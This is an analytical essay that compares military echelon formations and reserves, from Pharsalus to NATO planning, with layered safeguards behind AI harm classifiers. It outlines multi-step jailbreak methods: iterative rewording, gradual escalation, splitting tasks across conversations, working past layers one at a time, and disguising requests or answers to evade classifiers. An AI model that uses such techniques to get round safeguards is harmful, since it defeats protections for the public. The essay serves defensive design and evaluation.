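# The echelon formation as a model for backup safeguards behind an AI classifier

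## Echelons, layered safeguards and what the comparison assumes

An echelon formation is a diagonal line of military units. Each unit stands behind and to the right of the one ahead in a right echelon, or behind and to the left in a left echelon. The name comes from the French *échelon*, a rung of a ladder, because the staggered units look like rungs from above. Foot soldiers and cavalry fought in echelon in ancient times, and tanks and combat aircraft still use the formation. One purpose is to protect the unit in front, because an enemy who goes round that unit's side runs into the unit behind.

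Companies that run AI systems arrange their safeguards somewhat similarly. An automatic filter checks what a user asks for, and further safeguards stand behind it in case a harmful request gets through. It is an open question whether those safeguards support the filter as the rear squadrons support the leading one, especially when the attacker works in several steps. The usual name for the practice, defence-in-depth, is already borrowed from the military. Anyone who compares the safeguards to an echelon is committed to more specific claims, because an echelon includes a backup that strikes back at whoever gets past the front.

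### The formation and its flank

A line of cavalry fights to its front, so an attacker who reaches the end of the line meets only the few riders there. The others have to turn to face him, and they lose their order as they do. Lippitt, in *A Treatise on the Tactical Use of the Three Arms*, an American manual of 1865, ranked cavalry as the weakest of all arms on its flanks. He reckoned that a single squadron striking there suddenly would rout ten times its number.

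The manual's remedy is to post squadrons behind the main body, in echelons that extend outwards. Enemy cavalry must turn inwards to charge the main body's flank, which exposes their own flank to these squadrons. Lippitt wrote that they would then be "immediately charged in flank themselves; which would be destruction."

The stagger matters because cavalry needs at least two or three hundred yards of open ground ahead of it to build up speed, and a squadron directly behind another is blocked by its own side. Lippitt wanted a second line close enough to help the first if the enemy checked it, but "not so near as to partake in its disorder". He also advised keeping cavalry out of sight for as long as possible, since much of its effect came from surprise.

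In theory the process can repeat down the line. If the enemy turns on the second unit's flank, the third comes up and attacks the enemy's own flank. In practice this almost never happened, because most commanders recognised the trap and left the exposed flank alone. Much of the formation's protection therefore came from deterrence.

The echelon has uses besides guarding a flank. The stagger gives everyone in the formation a wide view, gives tanks large, overlapping fields of fire, and lets pilots keep each other in sight and manoeuvre together. Generals have also attacked in echelon, with a strong wing leading and a weaker one staying back to keep the rest of the enemy occupied. The comparison discussed here rests on the counter-attack. Overlapping fields of fire would fairly illustrate a different arrangement, in which two filters check the same text.

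### A request on its way through the layers

A large language model is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can generate text, such as answers, translations or computer code. They then train it further to decline requests for harmful help, such as help building a weapon. A classifier only sorts its input into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. On an AI service, it typically scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false refusals, meaning harmless requests that the safeguards block or the model declines.

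The front-line classifier is the first automatic filter that judges whether a request to the model is harmful. A backup layer is any safeguard that can stop or punish an attack the classifier has let through.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products shouldn't be stored in the same cupboard. The question is about chemicals that react with each other, but it resembles thousands of ordinary safety questions, so the front-line classifier scores it below the threshold and it goes on to the model. The model is trained to refuse some chemistry questions, but it answers this one with a short list of warnings. A second classifier scores the list before the parent sees it. It finds nothing like a recipe, so the service releases the list.

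Another layer, account-level monitoring, looks for patterns over time across many requests from one user or group and responds with bans or limits. A single question about bleach in a year of requests for homework help and dinner plans doesn't form a pattern. The parent has now passed four safeguards without noticing any of them, though either classifier could have wrongly refused the question if its threshold had been stricter.

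Real designs can be simpler than this. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes one with two layers. The first applies input hardening to every request. This type of defence takes little compute. It usually works by adding an instruction to the request, so it fails if the attacker's wording leads the model to ignore that instruction. After the model writes an answer, it reviews that answer for harm in a fresh context containing only the answer and the review instruction. If it finds harm, a refusal replaces the answer. This worked much better on one of the two tested models than on the other.

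The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI risks by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines the general strategy, defence-in-depth, as using several layers of independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. An earlier update in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that developers were adopting this strategy and combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The layers need to be independent because two that fail on the same requests give little more protection than one.

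### Jailbreaks in several steps

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model gives help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks need only one message. Bengio and colleagues list requests written in cipher or in languages that are rare in the training data. They note that many leading models now resist most of the methods on their list, but people keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

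A multi-step jailbreak spreads the work over several attempts, conversation turns, separate requests or layers of safeguards. These four kinds are worth distinguishing because a defender has to look in a different place for each.

The crudest attack is to keep rewording a refused request and trying again. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks in dialogue, summarises an automated method called PAIR, in which one language model refines its prompts against another using only the replies it gets back. PAIR succeeds in about twenty queries, so a filter that stops nineteen attempts out of twenty mostly just slows the attacker down. Such an attack leaves many refusals on one account, but a classifier that scores each request by itself has no access to that record.

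In gradual escalation, no single message looks bad. The conversation opens with harmless questions and moves in small steps until the model, following the earlier context, produces something it would have refused at the start. Crescendo is the best-known method of this type. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* concludes from such attacks that a detector has to consider the history of the dialogue, because a score for one prompt cannot capture an intent spread over many. It also cites a collection of 537 human-written jailbreak conversations as evidence that skilled attackers exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks do not reproduce.

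A detector that reads whole conversations has to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless conversations that develop in a similar way. A student working through a chemistry course and an attacker working towards a weapon, for example, can both ask a series of increasingly complex questions. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trained its detectors on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The harmless half includes "hard negatives", which resemble jailbreaks because they grow more complex step by step, run long or contain polite follow-up questions. Without such examples, a detector would learn to flag conversations for these features alone.

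An attacker can also split a task into innocent-looking requests, none of which needs to lead to the next, and combine the answers afterwards. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* includes 2,095 examples of such decomposition within conversations, compared with 4,986 of gradual escalation. But Bengio and colleagues illustrate decomposition with pieces in separate conversations, which a detector that reads one conversation at a time can't connect. Pieces sent from separate accounts are even harder to connect. Each piece may be harmless by any measure a classifier could use, because the harm comes from combining the answers, which the attacker can do on paper.

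The remaining kind of attack targets the layers one at a time. The attacker finds a wording that gets past the front-line classifier, then keeps it while working on the next layer. A cheap combination lock has the same weakness if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number. This works only if the attacker can tell which layer stopped a request. A service gives the attacker less information if it returns the same bare refusal whichever layer acted.

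An attacker can use more than one kind of attack. If an escalation ends in a refusal, the attacker can start again from a different opening, which makes the escalation a repeated attempt as well.

### The mapping and its four assumptions

Put side by side, the formation and the safeguards correspond like this:

| In the echelon | On an AI service |
|---|---|
| Foremost unit | The front-line classifier |
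| Its flank | Whatever that classifier does not read, or reads without recognising: an earlier turn, a separate conversation, an unfamiliar language |
| Reserve | The backup layers: the model's own refusals, a check on the answer, account-level monitoring |
| Counter-attack | Withholding the answer, or limiting or banning the account |

Safeguards are counted here in the order a request meets them. Bengio and colleagues instead count the model's own training as the first line of defence, and filters and monitoring as the second.

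The comparison fits best at the flank. Like a squadron, which is strongest in one direction, a classifier is strongest on text that resembles the examples its developers trained it on. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model to resist it, so they have to keep catching up with new methods of attack. The counter-attack fits less well, because withholding an answer is more like blocking an attack than returning it. Of the responses in the table, only a limit or a ban affects the attacker.

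A reserve that counter-attacks relies on four conditions. Translated to AI safeguards, they are:

1. An attacker cannot test or wear down the backup layer while the front-line classifier is still blocking the attack.
2. When an attack gets past the front-line classifier, the backup layer receives some signal that it has.
3. The backup layer acts before the attacker has the harmful answer.
4. An attacker whom the backup layer catches loses something costly to replace, such as an account, money or a working technique.

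On a battlefield, distance keeps the reserve out of reach, but safeguards that read text lack this protection because one message can reach the front-line classifier, the model and anything else that reads the conversation, and can carry wording meant for each of them. A reviewer that re-reads only the answer in a fresh context is partly protected, since it never sees the attacker's message. But that message helped shape the answer it reads. If the reviewer is also the same model that wrote the answer, Lippitt's warning about a second line that shares the disorder of the first seems to apply, because whatever led the model to write a harmful answer may also lead it to approve one.

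Detecting that the first layer has failed is a different sort of problem. A squadron commander can see the enemy ride past, but a classifier that scores a jailbreak as harmless raises no alarm, and the request looks like any other. How much this matters depends on how the developer connects the layers. In a veto arrangement, any layer can block a request alone, so no alarm is necessary if each layer checks everything. In an escalation cascade, a second check that uses more compute runs only on what the first check has flagged. If the first check misses a jailbreak, the backup never runs, as if the rear squadron had orders to move only when the front squadron called for help.

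*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* describes a design that originally used a classifier as a gate and protected only the requests that the gate flagged as risky. Of the 300 harmful requests in HarmBench, a test set for such defences, the gate cleared 116 as safe. Those 116 produced 73% of all the successful attacks on the design, a little over four times as many per request as the 184 that the gate had flagged. The final version drops the gate and protects every request.

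Lippitt's advice on timing is the opposite of what an AI safeguard needs. He thought it too late to charge cavalry already galloping at the infantry, and preferred to wait until their charge was over and they were in disorder. An AI safeguard has to act before the attacker sees a harmful answer, because the answer can't be taken back afterwards. A check that holds the finished answer until the review is complete meets this requirement by design. Monitoring that detects a pattern after a week of requests is in time only for later requests. That might be enough against a task split into pieces, if the monitoring detects the pattern before the attacker has the last piece.

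An attacker who is refused loses one query, which is far less than the men and horses that cavalry lose when caught in the flank. Account-level responses come closer to inflicting casualties. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring can help developers cut off malicious users, but that some misuse is difficult to detect and enforcement can hinder useful safety research. How much an attacker loses from a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account.

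A jailbreak is also as strong after it succeeds as it was before, whereas Lippitt held that cavalry is weakest directly after a successful charge. A flank reserve exists partly to exploit that weakness. If a jailbreak is universal, meaning that it works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, the attacker can use it again on the next request. The echelon was useful even when nobody attacked it, because commanders left the exposed flank alone when they expected losses from attacking it. Much of that deterrence is missing against a jailbreaker, who uses only one query per attempt and so has little reason to hold back.

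## What battles show about reserves and flanking attacks

Some commanders attacked an exposed flank anyway. At Pharsalus in 48 BC, Pompey relied on his cavalry to ride around Julius Caesar's flank, but Caesar had a reserve waiting. In Flanders in 1917, the German army kept whole divisions behind its front to drive out anyone who broke in, but the British eventually found a way to make them arrive too late. In the 1980s, NATO planned to hit Soviet reserves long before they reached the fighting. Together, these cases bear on all four conditions a counter-attacking reserve relies on: staying out of reach, learning that the front has broken, acting in time and inflicting losses on the attacker.

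### Pharsalus

Caesar and Pompey led the two sides in a Roman civil war, and their armies fought in central Greece on 9 August. The fullest account is Caesar's own, in book 3 of his *Civil War* (Loeb translation, 1914). He counted 22,000 men on his side in 80 cohorts, the battalions of a Roman army. He put Pompey's force at 110 cohorts, or 45,000 men, plus about 2,000 veterans. Caesar had roughly 1,000 cavalry against Pompey's 7,000.

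A stream with difficult banks protected Pompey's right wing, so he massed his cavalry, archers and slingers on his left. He had promised his officers that the cavalry would go round Caesar's open right flank and rout his army before their own side had thrown a weapon. Caesar heard about this promise only afterwards, but he could expect the attack because the stream left the cavalry only one way round, and he could see them forming up there.

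Caesar had drawn up his infantry in the usual three lines. He then took six cohorts from the third line to form a fourth, facing the cavalry. He told these men that the day's victory depended on them, and he ordered the third line to stay out of the fighting until he signalled with a flag. The fourth line had the job that Lippitt's manual gives to squadrons posted behind a flank, although its men were on foot and the formation wasn't a textbook echelon.

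The infantry lines met, and both held. Pompey's cavalry then charged together, followed by the archers, and Caesar's few horsemen fell back. As Pompey's cavalry spread out to get behind his line, Caesar signalled to the fourth line. By his account, its six cohorts attacked so furiously that every rider turned and fled for the hills. The cohorts killed the archers and slingers, who had lost their protection, then went round Pompey's left wing and attacked it from behind. Caesar sent in his third line, still fresh, and Pompey's army broke.

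Caesar put his own losses at no more than 200 soldiers and about 30 centurions, against some 15,000 enemy dead and more than 24,000 prisoners. His figures may be biased because he won the battle. Appian, a later Greek historian, put Caesar's dead at up to 1,200 and Pompey's at 6,000. Some modern historians also lower the estimate of Pompey's legionaries to between 36,000 and 38,000, which would still have left Caesar heavily outnumbered.

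Caesar didn't record how many men were in the fourth line. Plutarch's Life of Pompey (on Perseids) gives 3,000, while the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen (on Ellopos) preferred about 2,000. Six cohorts at a full strength of 500 would make 3,000, but Caesar's own totals average only 275 men per cohort, or about 1,650 in six, so Mommsen's number looks closer. On any of these figures, a small part of the army turned back a much larger body of cavalry.

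Caesar had reasons to tell the story this way. In his version he predicts before the battle that these cohorts will decide it, and afterwards he points out that he was right. The Society of Ancients, a group devoted to ancient military history, lists several other ancient accounts, but they are not all independent checks, because some of the shorter ones seem to draw on the main sources.

Plutarch and Caesar differ on how the front gave way. In Caesar's version, his cavalry fall back because they can't hold. In Plutarch's, Caesar gives a signal, the cavalry retire and the cohorts run out, which reads more like a trap than a rescue. In both versions, Caesar chose when to send in the cohorts. He had placed himself opposite Pompey, on the wing where the attack came, and could see his cavalry fall back.

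Reserves need to know when the front has given way, and Caesar could see this for himself. When a front-line classifier lets a jailbreak through, the failure isn't visible in the same way. Caesar also had to guard only one flank, because the stream protected the other. An AI developer has no such natural barrier and needs a backup safeguard for every kind of input that the classifier might misjudge.

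Pharsalus also shows what an attacker can lose. In the continuation of Plutarch's account on Perseids, the cavalry covered their faces against blows aimed at their mouths and eyes, and Caesar's men then let them escape. The reserve put the cavalry out of the battle without having to destroy them, and the archers and infantry on that wing suffered for their absence. Pompey had no second cavalry force to send, and he left the field when he saw the first one beaten. Among AI safeguards, only a ban that the attacker can't evade comes close to imposing such a loss.

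### Menin Road Ridge

By 1917 a reserve might have to cover several miles under shellfire before it could strike. The German army had rebuilt its defence around such reserves after the Battle of the Somme in 1916. Under its new instructions, troops no longer had to hold every piece of ground whatever its value. Small groups of men would hold an outpost zone up to 3,000 yards deep, with a main battle zone behind it. Attackers who pushed through would meet more defenders the further they went, while growing tired and losing touch with their artillery.

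Fresh troops then counter-attacked. The division holding the front used its own reserves first. If they weren't enough, an *Eingreif* division came up from about six or seven miles (10,000 to 12,000 yards) behind the front. The German word means intervening, with a sense of interlocking, because the arriving division joined the garrison already there. Ideally it struck before the attackers could dig in. If it missed that chance, the commanders took a day or two to prepare a second kind of counter-attack, with reconnaissance and proper artillery support.

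On 31 July 1917, the first day of the Third Battle of Ypres, the system worked much as its designers intended. In the centre the British advanced about 4,000 yards, further than the Germans had expected. Regiments from two *Eingreif* divisions then crossed the ridge behind the front, unseen by British airmen. They drove back the three most advanced British brigades, inflicting 70% casualties, and retook the village of St Julien before mud and gunfire stopped them. Further north, where the attackers had had time to dig in, similar counter-attacks achieved little.

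General Herbert Plumer, who took over the main part of the offensive in late August, planned around that difference. In his method, called "bite and hold", the infantry would take a limited piece of ground, stop, and prepare for the counter-attack they knew was coming. Plumer split the capture of the high ground into four steps, six days apart, and limited each advance to 1,500 yards. He kept more infantry for the later stages of each advance, where the Germans would counter-attack. His army's artillery grew from 112 heavy and 210 field guns and howitzers at the end of July to 575 heavy and medium and 720 field pieces. Airmen had maps of where German reserves were likely to assemble, and some were assigned only to look for those reserves.

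The first step, on 20 September, went like this:

- At 5:40 a.m. the infantry advanced through mist behind a belt of shellfire about 1,000 yards deep. They reached many German outposts while the men inside were still sheltering.
- By 7:45 the divisions on the high ground had reached their second objective. The leading troops dug in there for about two hours.
- By 8:00 three *Eingreif* divisions stood ready behind the German front.
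- At 9:53 the barrage moved on towards the last objective, only 300 to 400 yards away. The two Australian divisions took half an hour to get there.
- From about 10:00 to 1:30 p.m. the reserves of the German front divisions tried to counter-attack under heavy bombardment and got nowhere.
- After 3:00 p.m. airmen reported the leading regiments of the *Eingreif* divisions on the move. British artillery forced them to spread out and leave the roads, and by nightfall it had broken almost all their attacks.

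The *Eingreif* divisions were ready in the morning but did not reach the battle until late afternoon. By then the British infantry had been digging in for hours, with guns trained on the approaches. British aircraft sent 394 wireless messages that day, and about a third of them brought immediate artillery fire. One German counter-attack, near Poelcappelle, did push the British left back. The British counter-attacked and recovered most of that ground, though the line ended the day 600 yards short of its objective.

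The method caused heavy casualties even when it worked. The British official history records 20,255 British casualties from 20 to 25 September. The German official history gives 25,000 German casualties, but for 11 to 20 September, so we can't tell from these figures which side lost more. Some historians think contemporaries overrated the success, because the British lost more men for the ground they gained than in the attack on 31 July.

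It's also hard to say which of Plumer's changes defeated the reserves. The Strategist's *Flanders 1917 (part 2)* (2017) credits the short steps, because the Germans had waited for the advance to lose momentum and the British stopped before it did. Charles Bean, the Australian official historian, credited the guns. "The advancing barrage won the ground; the infantry merely occupied it," he wrote, in a passage on the Virtual War Memorial Australia website. The two explanations fit together, since infantry who stop early stay within reach of their own artillery. But the ground had also dried out since August, and the clear weather helped the airmen and gunners find their targets. So the Germans' failure on 20 September doesn't prove that short steps alone would have beaten them.

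The German commanders then moved all three regiments of each front division forward so that local reserves could join in sooner. After another defeat on 26 September, they put more machine-guns in the forward zone and placed one regiment of each *Eingreif* division close behind the front division. The British attacked again on 4 October, at Broodseinde, and took about 5,000 prisoners. Three days later the Germans thinned out the front again and moved the reserve battalions back. The British guns could hit troops stationed close enough to arrive in time before those troops could do anything, and troops further back came too late.

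Some AI safeguards avoid this trade-off. A service can hold a finished answer while a second classifier reads it, so that check is never too late, though the reply is slower. Account-level monitoring is more like an *Eingreif* division, which may arrive after the attackers have dug in. It may need many requests to detect a pattern, and by then an attacker may have an answer that banning the account won't take back.

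Plumer's short steps only loosely resemble a gradual jailbreak, in which the attacker asks for little in each message. The steps kept British soldiers close to their guns and gave them time to dig, whereas a jailbreaker uses small steps to make each message look harmless. Plumer's preparation is a better parallel to an adaptive attack, in which the attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. His staff had studied how the German reserves behaved and built the attack around it. Similarly, an attacker who expects a backup layer to check the answer can look for a form of answer that will pass.

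### NATO's plan to strike the second echelon

In Flanders the British caught the German reserves mostly as they came forward. NATO's planners in the 1980s hoped to strike enemy reserves much earlier. This time the reserves would belong to the attacker. NATO expected the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to invade West Germany in successive waves. These waves were also called echelons, though they would come one behind another instead of in a staggered line.

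The waves were a problem because a NATO division might beat the first and then have to fight a fresh one before it could recover. In the *Summary* of a 1987 report, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, explained why NATO had few ways to respond on the ground. Member states were unlikely to pay for many more divisions, West Germans wouldn't accept a plan to retreat across their country, and a defensive alliance wouldn't announce plans to send armies deep into the East. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had warned that he would have to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons within days of an attack.

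His alternative was Follow-on Forces Attack, in which NATO would use aircraft, artillery, rocket launchers and guided missiles against enemy ground forces that hadn't yet reached the fighting. NATO wouldn't have to destroy them all. Delaying them would also help, because troops who arrived a few at a time would be easier to defeat than a whole fresh wave. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Introduction and Background*, a chapter of the same report, traces the plan to a 1982 study at NATO's European headquarters. NATO formally approved the plan on 9 November 1984.

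Defenders had shelled reserves since the beginning of the nineteenth century, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in an article on a related American plan, but the distance had changed. In the office's *Principal Findings*, the original proposal extends from just beyond the troops in contact to hundreds of kilometres into enemy territory. By 1987 NATO's armaments directors had settled on a near-term interest in ranges of up to 150 kilometres, roughly fifteen times as far back as the *Eingreif* divisions had waited.

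NATO had to find the reserves as well as reach them. The Office of Technology Assessment judged NATO's ability to carry out the plan in 1987 "quite limited". Aircraft could attack bridges and targets that seldom moved, and they might catch columns of vehicles by flying along the roads. But NATO lacked enough surveillance to locate moving units, enough suitable munitions, and a way to move quickly from finding a unit to attacking it. The office stressed that every function in this chain was necessary and that they all had to work together. An attacker facing layered AI safeguards has a similar difficulty if every layer returns the same refusal, because the attacker can't tell which layer to work on.

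The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviets might also change their plans by putting more of their strength into the first wave, or by mixing their troops with NATO's early in the fighting, which would make the reserves harder to pick out. But moving forces forward before the war would give NATO more warning, and keeping them close to the front would make them easier to hit. Some critics doubted that the reserves mattered so much, because they expected most of the Soviet strength to be in the opening attack. Others thought it more efficient to wait until the targets came close.

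Nobody found out who was right, because the war that NATO designed the plan for never happened, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. As late as May 1990, Noel (1990) asked in *Follow On Force Attack*, a paper for the US Army War College, whether the concept had a future. The Office of Technology Assessment had already conceded in its review that "we can never know exactly what the Soviets would do". The plan is therefore evidence of what well-informed officers believed about reserves, but not that the strikes would have worked.

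The first condition is that an attacker can't reach the reserve until it has passed the front. Caesar's six cohorts could wait in sight of Pompey's cavalry. By 1917 German divisions waited miles back and still came under fire on their way forward, and in the 1980s NATO hoped to strike Soviet units that were a day or more from the battle. The safe distance grew with the range of the enemy's weapons. A safeguard that reads the attacker's own words can be attacked from the start, like a reserve already within range.

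### The limits of historical analogy

Pharsalus is a well-known example of a reserve because the reserve won the battle. Reserves that were never needed, or that a stronger enemy overran, are less likely to be retold. To estimate how often reserves stop flanking attacks, a historian would need a list of battles in which a commander posted one, whatever the outcome. Two battles and an untested plan, chosen as illustrations, are too few and too selective to give that estimate.

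Even a complete list of battles would miss part of an echelon's effect, because it would not include the attacks that the formation deterred. AI developers have a similar problem, since their logs don't include the requests that people decided not to send.

A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. Pharsalus shows that a small reserve can stop a much larger flanking force. Strong reserves behind a thin front aren't always enough, because on 20 September 1917 three *Eingreif* divisions were ready early in the morning and made almost no difference. Cases like these can also show where a defence failed. The *Eingreif* divisions arrived too late, and a developer can check an AI safeguard for the same fault.

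The size of a reserve's effect is much less likely to carry over from battles to AI safeguards. Caesar's reserve of fewer than 2,000 men may have routed 7,000 horsemen at Pharsalus because fear spread among the riders. Once some turned, the rest followed, leaving the archers and infantry on that wing exposed. If a backup layer blocks one of a thousand automated jailbreak attempts, the other 999 continue as before unless the block leads to a ban or a change in the safeguards. An AI developer has no reason to expect a small backup to have such a large effect.

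No one can refight Pharsalus without the fourth line to see how much difference it made. The closest comparison is Menin Road, where there were two attacks on much the same defences seven weeks apart, but the guns, the weather and the plan all changed in between. People who test AI safeguards can send the same few hundred harmful requests through a system with a backup layer switched on and then off, and count how many get through each time.

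## What each safeguard layer reads, and which ones an attacker's text reaches

Such a count measures how much a backup layer helps against one set of requests. Knowing what the layer reads helps predict whether it will help against the next set, because two layers that read the same words may make the same mistake. The table lists the layers roughly in the order a request reaches them, followed by three measures that read no text from the attacker. A service may use only some of these.

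| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | What it can do to the attacker | Does the attacker's text reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request | Before the model answers | Block the request | Yes |
| Trained refusals | The conversation so far and the developer's instructions | As the model answers | Decline | Yes |
| Probe | The model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text | As the model reads and writes | Stop the answer, or trigger a second check | Through the model |
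| Output classifier | The answer alone | During or after writing | Withhold the answer | Through the answer |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer together | During or after writing | Withhold the answer | Yes |
| Conversation monitor | All the turns of one conversation | During the conversation or later | Pause or end the conversation | Yes |
| Account-level monitoring | Records of many requests | Once a pattern appears | Limit or ban the account | Yes, but the attacker gets little feedback |
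| Human review | Cases that automatic layers pass on | Later still | Limit or ban the account | Yes, but the attacker gets little feedback |
| Identity check | Documents or credentials | Before access | Refuse access | No |
| Rate limit | The number of requests | When the count reaches the limit | Slow the attacker down | No |
| Removal of training data | The training material | Before the model exists | Leave less for the attacker to obtain | No |

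### How two developers arrange their layers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on a model the company released in September. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A two-stage monitor also scans every conversation for biological and chemical topics and for cybersecurity. The first stage is a fast classifier that only has to recognise these subjects. Anything it flags goes to a second model, which reasons about OpenAI's rules and blocks high-risk answers.

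This is an escalation cascade, so the second stage never runs on a conversation that the first stage misses. But it's easier to recognise that a conversation is about viruses than that it's dangerous, so the first stage should miss fewer dangerous conversations than a gate that checks for harm, such as the one that cleared 116 of HarmBench's 300 harmful requests. An attacker would have to disguise the subject as well as the intention.

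For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a probe that reads the model's activations. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses sending the answer to the user while a separate check reads it, then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different arrangement for Claude Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers that check both requests and answers, and later analysis of misuse patterns. If a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The notice is fair to people whose requests were harmless. It also shows an attacker that a classifier stepped in, rather than the model's own training, which helps anyone trying to get past the layers one at a time.

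Researchers don't all use the same names for the layers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, from cleaning the training data to an "output guard". Its output guard reads the request and the answer together, so it's really an exchange classifier. Some of the guard models it lists can also work at the input. A developer who uses the same model at both ends nominally has two layers, but a disguise that gets past the model at the input may also get past it at the output. The six stages end when the answer leaves the system, so they exclude account-level monitoring and bans, the responses most likely to penalize an attacker.

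### One message for several layers

Pompey's cavalry had to drive back Caesar's horsemen before it met the fourth line, and by then its own ranks had spread out. The echelon comparison first fails here, because a jailbreak message that gets past the input classifier reaches the model intact.

The model is exposed because it has no separate channel for instructions. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* explains, the developer's instructions, the user's message and any attached documents form one sequence of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The model may follow an instruction anywhere in that sequence. The attacker's message also affects the activations that a probe reads and the answer that an output classifier reads. An exchange classifier also reads the message itself.

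*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in an earlier Anthropic system that had an input classifier and an output classifier. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so that the input classifier missed it but the model pieced it together. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier missed it, and a single message could combine both methods.

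The disguise made the model's answers less accurate, though. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks of this sort. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%. So an attacker who gets past both classifiers may get a much worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

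An input classifier keeps the messages it blocks from reaching the model, so to that extent the reserve is out of reach while the front holds. But unlike Pompey, who had no copy of Caesar's fourth line to practise on, an attacker can study the model through requests the classifier has no reason to block, or practise on another model. Luo and Han's tests include attacks that their inventors developed with full access to one model's workings and then used on others.

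### Isolation against context

One way to protect a backup layer is to keep the attacker's message away from it, as the fresh-context review in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* does. A reviewer that receives only the answer is not exposed to any cover story or instructions in that message. But the attacker may still get the model to disguise a harmful answer so that the reviewer does not detect the harm.

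Isolation also removes information that the check may need. The answer "Yes, the second one works better, but use twice as much" could be advice about tomato fertiliser or about a poison, and it's impossible to determine which from the sentence alone. Coded language causes the same problem, because the key to the code may be in the request.

Cunningham and colleagues responded by replacing the input classifier with an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer alongside the request, a few tokens at a time, as the model writes. Their existing input classifier could do this without special training. They expected it to catch scattered requests once the model began putting the pieces together, and to recognise coded answers more often because it could compare them with the request. It held up better than the older pair of classifiers in red-team tests.

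The exchange classifier is exposed to manipulation because it is itself a language model and reads everything the attacker wrote. It only outputs a score, so it can't output a recipe, but a cleverly worded message might still lower that score.

A developer could run both kinds of check and let either one block the answer. The attacker would then need an answer that looks harmless both alone and beside the request. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility but tested the exchange classifier without an output classifier, to keep the design simple. The combination seems better than either check alone, though each check would add false refusals and running costs.

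A probe is another way to avoid the trade-off because it reads the model's activations rather than the words. A model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it, and some of the meaning may show in the activations even when the wording looks innocent. This would help to explain why, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely in their scores on jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did, although all three learned from the same kind of data. A probe also needs far less compute, about 377,000 calculations per token in one worked example, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic's later design therefore uses a probe as the front-line classifier on every exchange and calls a text classifier only when the probe's score is high.

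The attacker's text also reaches a probe, because it produces the activations the probe reads. But the probe makes a different kind of mistake. OpenAI pursues the same aim by separating the model's training to refuse biological misuse from the training of its classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards".

Developers need to check each layer separately because one layer can hide a failure in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. An early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards always refused them. Because the classifiers blocked these requests, testing only the full system would not have revealed that the model itself rarely refused them. After SecureBio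 reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

### Layers that wait for a pattern

A monitor that reads more of a conversation can also see more of the attacker's history. It needs a way to tell which messages belong together, and that depends on how people connect to the service. OpenAI runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra for a related purpose, which is to detect when the model acts outside a user's instructions. Some requests arrive without an identifier that links them to earlier ones. The monitor can raise an alert about these requests, but it can't connect them into a whole conversation or pause that conversation automatically. It also runs alongside the model without delaying it, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

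Account-level monitoring covers a longer period. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automatic review and, in some cases, human review. OpenAI may then block more of the account's requests, restrict its access or ban it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk. Here a late layer strengthens an early one against a particular user, which is closer to a counter-attack than a single refusal is.

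These responses can be hard to limit to one person, because a company that builds an app on OpenAI's model may send requests from thousands of people through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against that user without cutting off the rest.

These layers act late, but OpenAI thinks this may be tolerable for biological weapons. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one answer getting past one layer. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it would offer little reassurance if one answer were enough.

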